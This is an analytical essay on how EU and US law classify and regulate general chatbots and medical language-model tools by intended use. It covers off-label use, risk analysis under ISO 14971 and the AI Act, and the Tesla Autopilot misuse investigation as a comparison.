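In January 2026 the agency revised its wellness guidance to give more weight again to a product's stated purpose. It now accepts that a non-invasive product can estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes under certain conditions, including that it must not guide medical treatment. The statutory definition of a device had not changed in the meantime.

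### One chatbot under both systems

The table applies both regimes to the chatbot from the start of this section, whose provider markets it broadly but excludes certain uses in the terms of service.

| Use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter ranks applicants | High-risk under Annex III | Not a matter for device law |
| A patient asks what is causing a symptom | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body | Possibly a device; the decision support exemption is unavailable |
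| A doctor asks the same question | Same test as for the patient | Possibly exempt, if the doctor can check the reasons |
| A hospital uses it to prioritise emergency patients | High-risk if the provider's presentation covers this use | Exemption less likely, because staff have little time to check |

For hiring, the EU result follows from the advertising and from paragraph 12. The filter does not help the provider, because ranking people by suitability is an evaluation and usually involves profiling. US federal law has no equivalent category of high-risk hiring software. Employment discrimination law applies to how an employer selects people, whatever the software company wrote in its terms.

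The EU answer is less certain for questions about symptoms. Asking a chatbot about a rash is not in itself a use listed in Annex III. The closest entry covers emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients. The Commission includes in that entry a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service, even if it makes no diagnosis. Questions about ordinary symptoms come under the medical device route, so the first question is whether the chatbot is a medical device.

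Paragraph 12 may not help much with that question. The Commission accepts that the AI Act does not extend product laws to products they do not already cover, so whether the chatbot is a device depends on device law. The picture of the parent and the rash is promotional material, which also counts under device law. Without that picture, a company that says only "ask me anything" might be presumed to intend CV ranking but not diagnosis. That would be odd, because a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. The Commission presents its general principles as applying to both routes into the high-risk category, so it may not intend this difference.

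In the US, the patient's question could make the chatbot a device if the FDA found an intention to diagnose, but the agency might not take enforcement action. Its policy on device software has long listed simple symptom checkers, which suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor, among the products it does not intend to regulate actively. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions and settles on one answer does much more than a simple symptom checker, and it is unclear how far the policy would cover it.

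### What AI companies' policies exclude

Large AI companies tend to set conditions on these uses rather than forbid them outright. They revise their policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Policy | Hiring | Health | Health product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review | No tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved | ChatGPT Health (January 2026) |
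| Anthropic, September 2025 | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure of AI use, where the output is consumer-facing | Same conditions; general wellness advice exempt | Claude for Healthcare (January 2026) |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision | Same rule; no misleading claims of expertise | Fitbit health coach (preview from October 2025) |

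All three policies rely on human review, but under the Commission's draft, human review does not affect whether a purpose falls within Annex III. A rule that allows CV screening as long as a person checks the result does not exclude that use, and a regulator could reasonably read it as evidence that the company intends it. The company might reply that the policy is mainly for businesses building their own products, and that a business that turns a general system into a recruitment tool may become the provider of that tool. This defence is stronger for a model sold to developers than for a finished chatbot sold to employers.

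ChatGPT Health raises the same problem in medicine. OpenAI states that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but invites users to connect their medical records and offers to help them understand their test results. Numan's plan to explain customers' blood tests raised the same question at the MHRA workshop. OpenAI initially excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the launch of ChatGPT Health. In the US, the decision support exemption does not cover it because the users are patients, so OpenAI has to rely on the wellness policy, the FDA's discretion or a distinction between explaining a result and diagnosing a condition.

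### Deciding by function or by stated purpose

Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) argue that health applications built on large language models should be classified by their function rather than their stated purpose. A wrong answer about chest pain endangers a patient just as much when the terms of service rule out medical use. Classifying by stated purpose also puts companies that pay for clinical studies and authorisation at a disadvantage, because a competitor can offer the same answers with a disclaimer and attract the same patients.

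The AI Act already applies a function test in one area, the rule on safety components whose failure would endanger people. The Commission notes that the provider has less influence over the result of this test than over one based on intent, because the main evidence is the system's architecture and failure modes. In its example, an AI system makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The system has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

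This approach is difficult to extend to a chatbot. A combustion controller does one job, so engineers can list the ways it might fail. A general chatbot can do relevant tasks in most of the eight areas of Annex III, including marking exams and assessing asylum applications. If being capable of a high-risk use were enough to make a system high-risk, every general tool would be high-risk, even for a customer who only wants help with emails. The chatbot's provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements for all of those areas, but could not say what level of accuracy was adequate, because that depends on the use.

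The Commission tries to avoid this outcome. It would not classify software for evaluating tenders as a recruitment tool just because the software could theoretically evaluate a self-employed bidder, as long as the software selects the proposal rather than the person. Nor would it treat a general recommender system as an election tool just because some of the content it recommends is political.

The other main argument for relying on the stated purpose is legal certainty. A provider must comply with the high-risk requirements when it releases the system. By then it can test a declared use, but not one that its customers have not yet thought of. This argument is persuasive for a company that keeps to its declaration. It is much weaker for the company with the recruiter on its website, which should expect recruiters to buy the product.

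The case is harder when a company markets its chatbot broadly and says nothing specific. The product's ordinary behaviour then seems better evidence than its theoretical capability or its terms of service. A regulator could test whether the chatbot will rank ten CVs or name the likely cause of a patient's chest pain. The provider can run the same test before release and change the result by blocking the use, which preserves some certainty. The Commission's voting-advice example already relies on this kind of evidence. The drawback is that providers would have to build refusals that still work when users rephrase the request, and some would probably block harmless requests too, such as an applicant asking for an honest opinion of their own CV.

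## Does a system steered by prompts have a fixed intended use?

A provider can test its product before release and block unwanted uses, but only those it has anticipated. Anticipating them is difficult when users type in the task themselves. Even a specialised medical product with a narrow statement of intended use may answer questions well outside it, because the underlying language model was trained on data covering far more than that use.

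In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that such products don't fit the way EU device law manages risk. They want providers to start from what the model can do and work back to a statement of its use. Smith and Price (2025), replying in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, accept part of the problem but doubt that it is as new as it looks.

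### Reasoning forward from a stated use

Onitiu and colleagues call the existing method, in which everything follows from the statement of intended use, "forward-walking". Their first example is software whose only task is to find signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays. The manufacturer uses its statement to work out what could go wrong, such as a measurement error or a doctor relying too heavily on the result, then controls those risks and monitors the product after release.

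Under this method, the manufacturer already adds data from real use to the risk file and updates its estimates. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which proposes using language models to help with this work, also describes a file that changes with the software, complaints and market data. But each time, the manufacturer judges the product against the intended use it wrote down. If the manufacturer left out a likely misuse, it will probably underestimate the risk at every later step.

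### The lung cancer example

Onitiu and colleagues then replace the single-task software with a fine-tuned language model, meaning a general model given further training for medical work. A general practitioner (GP) uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray and asks for possible diagnoses during the consultation. The provider has stated these limits:

- the tool supports referrals on suspicion of lung cancer;
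- the patients are 40 to 85 years old and have common symptoms of the disease;
- the tool is not for emergency care;
- it does not replace the doctor's decisions about follow-up, such as a referral for a CT scan.

One GP asks the model to report whether an X-ray looks suspicious for lung cancer, which is the intended use. Another uploads an X-ray and notes and asks the model to rule out a lung abscess, a pocket of pus usually caused by infection. To answer, the model may have to distinguish an abscess from a tumour and from empyema, which is pus between the lung and the chest wall. Onitiu and colleagues conclude that the system's intended use now extends to patients with "any kind of lung disease".

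The software is the same in both cases, and the second patient could easily be a 60-year-old with a cough who fits the stated population. Only the question has changed, and the provider's evidence doesn't cover the new one. A study of how well the tool finds tumours is little evidence of how often it misses an abscess, and a patient whose abscess is missed may go untreated.

The wording of the prompt also matters. A GP who asks about an abscess has normally examined the patient and already suspects one. Onitiu and colleagues worry that the model will favour whatever diagnosis the prompt suggests, especially if the notes omit something. This could also happen with a question about cancer, so staying within the intended use doesn't remove the problem. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, notes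 that slightly rephrasing a request can produce a different response. The agency considers it unreasonable to expect anyone to test every possible input.

### When a risk control creates a new hazard

Onitiu and colleagues find three tensions between language models and forward reasoning. One is the spread of uses and users, and another arises when the provider tries to make the model safer.

Suppose reviewers find that the lung tool sometimes invents symptoms, such as attributing signs of pneumonia to a patient whose notes mention none, and then diagnosing empyema. The provider must estimate the risk, but it can't say how often this will happen across all the questions doctors might ask. Guidance on ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer in that position to estimate risk from the severity of the harm alone. The whole tool looks unacceptable if the provider assumes the worst harm for every invented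 detail, but rating the severity low because language models normally invent things will underestimate the harm in cases that injure someone.

Estimating severity separately for each task would help, because risk can differ between tasks. According to *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), a model that writes the conclusions of radiology reports has a notably different risk profile from one that summarises doctors' notes. To make separate estimates, though, the provider would first need to know the tasks.

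The provider then tries to correct the fault. Reviewers rate the model's answers and the provider trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The provider also trains it on more worked examples of empyema. Reviewers can penalise obvious falsehoods, but the tool's description of pneumonia was medically accurate and was wrong only because this patient did not have pneumonia. The extra training may therefore improve the model's answers about empyema, which is outside the stated use, while leaving it able to invent symptoms. Doctors also disagree about possible diagnoses, so the ratings reflect the reviewers' biases.

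This is probably the most original part of the argument, because it describes a safety measure that widens what the product can do. It is still a thought experiment. How often such training has this effect would have to be measured, and could differ between models. *Hallucinations in medical devices* gives limited support, noting that retraining a model that keeps learning in use can unintentionally make it worse at some tasks.

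### New uses after release

Uses that appear after the product is on the market are still in tension with a fixed intended use. Onitiu and colleagues expect medical language models to handle new symptoms, diseases and patient groups once in use, with little human supervision.

This argument partly conflates adaptive and prompt-driven systems. A model that the provider has locked against later changes may still perform tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, but it already had those abilities at release, and a doctor has only now discovered one of them. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device that keeps learning in use. The provider of a locked product could in principle have found the abscess use by testing, so the problem is more manageable than the word "new" suggests.

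Even if the model is locked, monitoring it is harder than monitoring single-task software. A hospital can compare a cancer detector's results with later biopsies. When a doctor asks an open question, the provider needs to know both whether the answer was right and whether the question was sensible. Onitiu and colleagues add that EU monitoring after release concentrates on malfunctions and serious harm; a mediocre answer about an abscess might not count as either.

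### Reasoning backward from capabilities

They suggest that the provider solve this by asking what the model can do within a given language task, such as answering questions, and which intended uses follow from that. They call this "backward-walking", after a computer science technique in which a program starts with a hypothesis and looks for facts that would support it. The analogy is loose, since going from a model's abilities to its possible uses looks more like reasoning forward from facts. But the provider does start with a hypothesis, in this case that the model can help detect lung cancer, and tests it before settling the statement of intended use.

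The provider would first identify what Onitiu and colleagues call task-specific options. These include which questions the model can safely answer, how doctors need to phrase them, and where the answers would meet a clinical need. The provider might make the model refuse some questions or show how uncertain it is about others.

The provider would then record the trade-offs for each task. For example, an open question about the common risk factors for lung cancer and lung abscess allows a wider range of answers than a request to assess one X-ray, and has different hazards. Prompts that lack information also worsen the problem of invented answers. The provider would have to document which of these risks its controls reduce, and why the rest are acceptable for that task.

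Finally, some risks remain however well the provider tunes the model, and widespread use exposes more patients to them. Onitiu and colleagues suggest real-time monitoring, possibly with automated fact-checking of the output. They also want "boundary specifications" that define how much misuse counts as systematic.

The proposal is meant to complement existing risk management, whose steps would stay the same. It covers only the device's manufacturer, although the company that built the underlying model holds some of the necessary information. Such a model counts as "software of unknown provenance" under device software standards, and the manufacturer would need better documentation from the supplier to assess it.

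Dividing the use into tested tasks, as the proposal suggests, would make the statement of intended use more precise, but Onitiu and colleagues also say that the provider's account of that use must be "far more open-ended". An open-ended statement would be hard to reconcile with the MHRA's rule of thumb that every claim should be testable. The proposal is more convincing if only the exploration is open-ended and the provider finishes with a narrow statement.

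### The reply from Smith and Price

Smith and Price object that a gap between what a medical product can do and what its maker intends is not new. Doctors use drugs and devices off-label, and companies find new purposes for drugs they developed for small groups of patients. Connected devices can also have risks that change over their lifetime. In each case regulators have had to decide which limits to place on the maker and which questions to leave to medical practice, a boundary people were arguing about long before AI.

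They accept that language models have unusually broad abilities, and that open-ended conversation makes it harder to tell a technical capability from an intended use. However, they doubt that more forecasting would solve this. Because datasets, clinicians and hospitals vary, a provider would struggle to separate the uses it could reasonably foresee from those that actually occur. Trying to account for every use before release could make regulation "unworkable".

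This objection is strongest against a duty to assess every foreseeable use, which is how Smith and Price read the proposal. Onitiu and colleagues ask only for a set of actual tasks for which the provider can show the product is safe. A provider could sample common questions without predicting all of them. It would still miss rare questions where the system goes badly wrong, so Smith and Price are right that much of the safety work has to happen after release.

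They also think health systems will often be better placed than providers to do that work, because hospitals control the final steps of implementation. According to the MHRA report, participants in the AI Airlock workshop similarly suggested that the organised health system and outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors" for products used beyond their purpose, since lay users may not know what that purpose is.

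Smith and Price's last concern is that the backward method would give the manufacturer, which already writes its own statement of intended use, more influence over its own regulation. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to check which abilities the manufacturer had tested and which it had left out.

### How off-label use is governed

The comparison with off-label practice is central to the reply, but the rules differ by country and between drugs and devices.

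In the United States, the FDA regulates products, while the states regulate medical practice through licensing and medical boards. The United States Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) preserves a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Davis (2024) explains in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that doctors who use a device off-label must know the product and have a sound scientific reason for the use, and that they may face malpractice claims if it goes wrong. The maker has much less freedom, because the FDA treats promotion of an off-label use as evidence that the maker has misbranded the product.

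The manufacturer may also have to warn hospitals. Davis discusses *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a 2017 Washington State case about a surgical robot. The manual advised against using the robot to remove the prostate in obese patients, but a surgeon used it on an obese man, who had serious complications and died four years later. The state's supreme court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The court did not call the use off-label, though Davis thinks it was.

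EU law does not forbid doctors from prescribing medicines off-label. *Off-label drugs in laryngology*, a consensus statement from the European Laryngological Society, says that national rules still apply and that prescribers take full responsibility for harm, even when the patient has consented. For devices, the Medical Device Regulation mentions off-label use without defining it. Manufacturers must not suggest uses outside a device's intended purpose. After release, they must look for systematic misuse or off-label use to check whether the stated purpose is correct.

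Team-NB's *Data generated from 'Off-Label' Use of a device* (2022) explains how the association of EU notified bodies interprets this duty, and Team-NB (2026) still lists the paper as active. It takes "systematic" to mean repeated or continuous use outside the approved purpose, rather than an occasional attempt to help a patient who has no approved alternative. A manufacturer that finds systematic off-label use should try to reduce it, but also ask whether doctors have a genuine need for it. If they do, the manufacturer can run a formal clinical investigation and apply to extend the purpose. Records of off-label use are rarely enough on their own, because without a study protocol Team-NB would give even a large number of them about as much weight as individual case reports.

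In Great Britain, the MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device* warns clinicians that they act at their own risk unless the manufacturer has approved the use, and that they or their employer could be liable for damages. If no suitable device exists, they should carry out and document a risk assessment, tell the patient when seeking consent, and note the off-label use in the patient's record. In one example, which resembles the problem with prompts, a laboratory that runs a diagnostic test on a type of sample the manufacturer did not recommend is responsible for the result and should have strong data to support it.

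### Where the comparison with off-label use fails

These rules mostly assume that a clinician has decided to go beyond the label. But a GP who asks about cancer and then adds a question about an abscess may not notice that they have gone beyond it. Even a GP who did notice would hardly have time to write a risk assessment for each prompt during a ten-minute appointment.

Doctors also have less evidence to rely on. A drug's composition is the same for every patient, so reports of off-label use can accumulate into evidence. A colleague's good results with the lung tool might not hold for a differently worded prompt or a later version. Davis doubts that doctors know enough about AI to make a fully informed decision about using it off-label. Professional rules may not help much either. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, found that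 the codes of conduct of UK health regulators did not mention AI. One of the 42 people in their pilot survey pointed out that approvals assume clinicians use AI within their own competence, although nobody can ensure that inexperienced users do.

Sometimes no user has chosen the new use. In one of the FDA's examples, software meant to summarise a consultation adds a diagnosis that nobody raised. In another, an app meant to report known interactions between a herb and a drug also recommends a different combination, although the patient asked only about interactions. Off-label rules are little help in these cases because they regulate a clinician's choice, and the fault is in the product.

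The comparison is also weaker for patients who use these tools by themselves. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that people increasingly use general-purpose models for health decisions, despite warnings against it. These patients have no professional duties, and there may be no clinician to take responsibility. Even hospitals in the EU will probably have less freedom to use these tools off-label once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices.

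Prompts are easier to govern than drugs in one respect. Team-NB notes that manufacturers can't supervise every device and often learn of off-label use from published case reports. The provider of an online language model may be able to see users' questions, if its contracts and privacy law allow. It could then apply Team-NB's distinction by treating one abscess question as an exception and hundreds a week as a reason to review the product.

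### Does a prompt change the intended use in law?

Under EU device law, the manufacturer's own materials determine a product's intended purpose, not the user's prompt. When the GP asks a lung cancer tool about an abscess, only the actual use changes, and that use is off-label. Onitiu and colleagues describe the practical problem accurately, but they are wrong if they mean that the prompt itself widens the product's intended use in law.

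Many such prompts could still lead to a change in the legal purpose, though only the manufacturer can make that change. If a third of GPs' questions concern infections, the manufacturer must consider whether its stated purpose is correct. It can then discourage those questions, or gather evidence and extend the purpose to cover them.

American law leaves a little more room for argument. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) allows the FDA to infer intention from a product's design. An open text box is a design choice, since the lung tool's provider could have offered a single button marked "check for lung cancer" instead. The text box alone would be weak evidence that the provider intended the tool for abscesses, but the evidence would be stronger if an advertisement also invited doctors to ask anything about a chest X-ray. If the device were authorised, the provider's knowledge that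 doctors ask about abscesses would not be enough by itself to establish that intention.

The FDA's discussion paper makes a more careful version of Onitiu and colleagues' claim. If a maker does not sufficiently control a generative model, the agency may find it difficult to confirm the limits of the device's intended use. Many lower-risk devices reach the American market by the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This includes comparing the two devices' intended uses, which is hard to do if the FDA can't establish the limits of the new device's use. The paper, which is not official guidance, also suggests that makers consider whether generative AI is the right technology for the task.

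### What a provider would do differently

Onitiu and colleagues do not set out a protocol. For the lung tool, the difference might look like this:

| Stage | Starting from the stated use | Starting from the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | Decide that the tool is for lung cancer referrals | Treat that as a hypothesis and try other questions GPs are likely to ask |
| Testing | X-rays with and without cancer | Also reworded questions, incomplete notes and similar diseases |
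| After correcting invented symptoms | Retest the detection of cancer | Also check how answers about other diseases have changed |
| Statement | Purpose, patients, users and exclusions | The same, plus the types of question the evidence supports |
| After release | Look for errors and off-label use | Also set in advance how many outside questions trigger a review |

A careful manufacturer would already do some of what is in the right-hand column. The manufacturer can easily foresee that a GP with a chest X-ray and a text box will ask about infections, so existing law would require it to consider that misuse. The main difference under the backward method is that the results could still change the statement. If the tool handled abscesses well, the provider could collect clinical evidence and add abscesses to the statement. If it handled them badly, the provider could block the question or redesign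 the product.

A company that discovers an extra ability this way will be tempted to advertise it, but good answers to a few dozen test questions are much weaker evidence than a clinical study. The method would need a firm rule that the provider can't claim a use just because exploratory testing went well.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the method. The lung tool is hypothetical, and Onitiu and colleagues did not run their two prompts through a model. A reasonable test would have separate teams prepare risk files for the same product, some starting from the stated use and others from the model's abilities. Researchers could then collect doctors' questions from the first few months of supervised use and count how many of the harmful or out-of-scope questions each team had anticipated. They should also record the hours each team spent, because Smith and Price's main practical objection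 is that the work may never end.

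## How is misuse foreseen before release?

Whether a provider starts from a stated use or from what its model can do, it ends up with a list of things users might try. It must then decide which would make the product too dangerous to release. Medical device makers do this through a risk analysis, usually under ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't give a figure.

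### The steps of a risk analysis

The earlier case of a doctor who types a question about a child's dose into the note-taking tool's text box can illustrate the procedure.

1. The maker lists the users, their tasks and the places where they work. MHRA's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021) asks for occasional users too, such as maintenance staff, and for details of users' training, including how it decays over time.
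2. The maker identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm. The hazard here is a wrong dose on the screen.
3. It traces how the hazard could reach a patient. For example, the model gives an adult dose, the doctor is running late and prescribes it, and the child takes too much.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
5. It adds controls in a fixed order of preference. Safe design comes first, such as replacing the text box with a few editing buttons. Next come protective measures, such as an alert when a question mentions a dose, and then warnings and training.
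6. It judges the remaining risk, for each hazard and then for the whole product, against the benefits of the intended use.

Warnings come last because they work only if the user reads and remembers them, and a hurried doctor may not do either. The maker also has to verify that each control works and hasn't introduced a new risk.

ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion to the standard, deals with machine learning. To address misuse, its final draft, in CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), recommends that the team include people who know the clinical workflow. Manufacturers should account for errors that arise because users can't see how the software works, and for failures that happen "silently", without any signal to the user. The draft also recommends setting performance criteria before development starts, so that test results don't influence the criteria.

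But the published version (ISO, 2026) does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. The maker of the note-taking tool can still use ISO 14971 itself, but the new guidance doesn't cover the part of its product that is hardest to predict.

### Misuse in Article 9 of the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar procedure for high-risk systems, and a device maker can combine the two. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, Article 9(2)(a) requires the provider to identify the risks of using the system as intended. Point (b) requires it to estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. But point (d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which doesn't mention misuse.

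Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks it has "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, as far as is technically feasible. This makes it hard to defend a literal reading that would let a provider work out that doctors will ask about children's doses, estimate the harm and do nothing. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page also describes mitigation as covering risks in light of foreseeable misuse. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly interprets the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

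The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Recital 65 adds that providers should not have to give the system extra training specifically to address misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so.

Article 9 is weaker on testing for misuse. It requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. It has no equivalent wording for misuse, so a provider could arguably meet its thresholds without ever asking the tool for a dose. A careful provider would set a threshold for that question too.

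### Slips, mistakes, shortcuts and abnormal use

People depart from instructions for different reasons, which call for different remedies. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes unintentional errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Errors include slips, such as pressing the wrong button; lapses, such as forgetting a step; and mistakes, where someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. Violations are usually well-meant shortcuts to get the job done, and HSE considers sabotage rare.

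Standards classify the same behaviour differently. The usability standard IEC 62366-1 (IEC, *Medical devices*, 2020) counts errors as part of normal use, because even a competent person using a device as intended will make some. It defines abnormal use as a deliberate act that violates normal use and that the maker has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface. The IEC process can be used to identify the risks of abnormal use, but the maker has to assess and reduce them some other way.

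ISO 14971 requires a maker to consider any reasonably foreseeable misuse, deliberate or not, and has no category of abnormal use. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, says IEC 62366-1 covers only a "good user", while ISO 14971 also covers a bad one. In its example, a patient shares single-use lancets with relatives, against the instructions. The maker must address this under ISO 14971, although it falls outside IEC 62366-1.

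| Behaviour | Example with the note-taking tool | Most useful remedy | Must the maker plan for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | Clicking "save" before correcting the draft | Better design, since training does not prevent slips | Yes, under both standards |
| Mistake | Believing that the tool covers children | Training and clearer information | Yes, under both |
| Deliberate shortcut | Signing without reading, to catch up | Design, detection and workable rules | Yes under ISO 14971 if predictable; arguably under IEC 62366-1 if the interface could prevent it |
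| Abnormal use | Disabling the review screen | Measures outside the interface, such as access controls | Only under ISO 14971, and only if foreseeable |

The third row, in which a doctor signs without reading, is the hardest to classify. IEC gives deliberate disregard of safety information as an example of abnormal use, and the doctor may well be doing that. But the definition also requires that the maker has no reasonable interface controls left to add. If the tool lets doctors sign with one click, and could instead ask them to confirm each medicine, the maker still has such a control available.

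The line between foreseeable and unforeseeable misuse is also imprecise. The Johner Institute considers an action reasonably foreseeable once it has happened a single time, which is stricter than the definition requires. Its example of unforeseeable misuse is a surgeon using a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental operations on tiny nerves. It also warns makers that failing to anticipate a use does not make that use unforeseeable. Under any of these tests, almost all ordinary medical questions typed into a language model would be foreseeable.

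### Four harms a month

Estimating probability is the hardest step. The following figures are invented. Suppose hospitals use the tool in 200,000 consultations a month, and in 0.5% of them the doctor asks for a dose outside the indication. The tool gets 4% of these questions wrong, and 10% of the wrong answers harm a patient:

200,000 × 0.005 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 4 harms a month

That is 1,000 questions, 40 wrong answers and 4 harmed patients. Before release, the maker can know some of these figures much more accurately than the rest.

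| Figure | What the maker can know before release |
|---|---|
| 200,000 consultations | A fair forecast, from contracts and the size of the clinics |
| 0.5% ask for a dose | Little more than a guess, unless a similar product has logs |
| 4% of answers are wrong | Testable, if the test questions resemble real ones |
| 10% of wrong answers cause harm | Mostly clinical judgement, though simulations can show how often doctors notice an error |

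The wrong-answer rate is the easiest to measure. If the maker tests 500 dose questions and finds 20 wrong answers, the true rate is probably between about 2.5% and 6%, which would mean 2.5 to 6 harms a month. This estimate assumes that the test questions are like those doctors will ask, with the same abbreviations and missing details.

The share of doctors who ask is much less certain. The formula multiplies its figures, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. The tool causes 40 harms a month if 5% of consultations include a dose question, and 0.4 a month, or about five a year, if 0.05% do. If the 10% is also wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the estimate ranges from one harm every two years to 400 a month.

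A small pilot would not measure the share reliably. If the true share is 0.5%, there is about a one in five chance that 300 consultations will include no dose question. If the maker then enters zero in the formula, the calculated risk is zero. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* calls this kind of behaviour "risk hacking" and points out that it rewards companies for collecting less data. A maker could instead use a cautious upper estimate, which would be about 1% after 300 consultations without a dose question, double the assumed share.

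The maker can also make the same figures look better or worse by changing how it defines the probability of harm. If four harms are expected in 200,000 consultations a month, the probability is 1 in 50,000 per consultation, but the probability of at least one harm in a given month is about 98%. The paper recommends calculating risk under several such definitions. It also argues that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which severity decides which risks need a probability estimate. A wrong dose for a child would clearly qualify. ISO's fallback of relying on severity alone is similar.

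HSE warns against giving precise probabilities of human failure without documenting the assumptions and data behind them. The calculation above is still useful because it identifies the figure the maker most needs to find out. It also shows how a wrong assumption can cancel out the benefit of a control. Suppose the maker blocks 90% of dose questions, reducing the estimate from 4 harms a month to 0.4. If doctors ask ten times as often as the maker assumed, the tool will cause 4 harms a month despite the block.

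### Driver assistance

Carmakers face the same problem with drivers who stop watching the road. Their equivalent of the intended setting is the operational design domain, the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. A car can check many of these with its map and sensors, whereas a note-taking tool would have difficulty detecting whether it is being used in an adult clinic. The maker still has to decide whether to block use outside the domain or only advise against it.

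ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that can arise even when no component has failed. The system may work as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation or for a driver who misuses it in a foreseeable way. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system to deal with known hazards and test it to look for unknown ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

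Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when inattention is predictable and the controls are weak. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 reported crashes. It excluded 489, some because Autopilot was not in use or another vehicle was at fault, and some for lack of data. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency sorted the other 467 into three groups:

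- 211 in which the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided, or hit less hard;
- 145 in which the car left a slippery road;
- 111 in which the driver had inadvertently switched off the steering assistance.

NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Tesla's system and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Such misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In the crashes on slippery roads, drivers had been able to use the system in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations.

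The evidence of inattention is fairly strong. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 109 crashes had enough data to show how long the hazard was visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

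NHTSA also faulted Autopilot's design. It compared Autopilot with similar systems from other makers and found it an "industry outlier", with a weak check on drivers' attention and few restrictions on use. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its steering assistance if the driver persisted, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other systems resumed assistance automatically after the driver steered. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. A note-taking tool could have a similar problem if it writes convincing drafts and lets a doctor approve them with one click.

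Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 to improve the warnings through a software update. The company said in its filing that the controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. But AutoInformed reported that Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis and said it was acting voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated nearly 99% of the vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update works. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 after crashes involving updated cars. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that a member of Congress was still pressing the agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's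 more advanced Full Self-Driving system.

### What each source of foresight misses

The MHRA expects makers to review known problems with similar products. It normally regards user testing and a structured analysis of possible failures as the minimum. AI companies also use adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and some have access to logs from earlier products.

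**Incident records** show that a misuse has happened and can do harm, which makes it hard for a maker to call it unforeseeable. But they cover only what somebody noticed and reported. Even automatic reports from connected cars leave large gaps. NHTSA found that Tesla's largely covered crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed, while only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 involved airbags. It also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that were missing from Tesla's reports. A wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects, or that makes a child drowsy for an afternoon, is even less likely to be reported. The MHRA recommends using existing data only as background, because it was collected for another purpose.

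**Usability studies** are better at revealing confusion. When a doctor misreads a label, testers can see it happen and ask why. According to the MHRA, these studies are most reliable when the participants resemble the real users and the tasks cover real use well. Rare requests are hard to cover. If 15 doctors each complete four simulated consultations, the chance that anyone will ask for a dose is only about one in four, assuming the same 0.5% share. The true chance is probably lower, because participants tend to do the tasks they are given.

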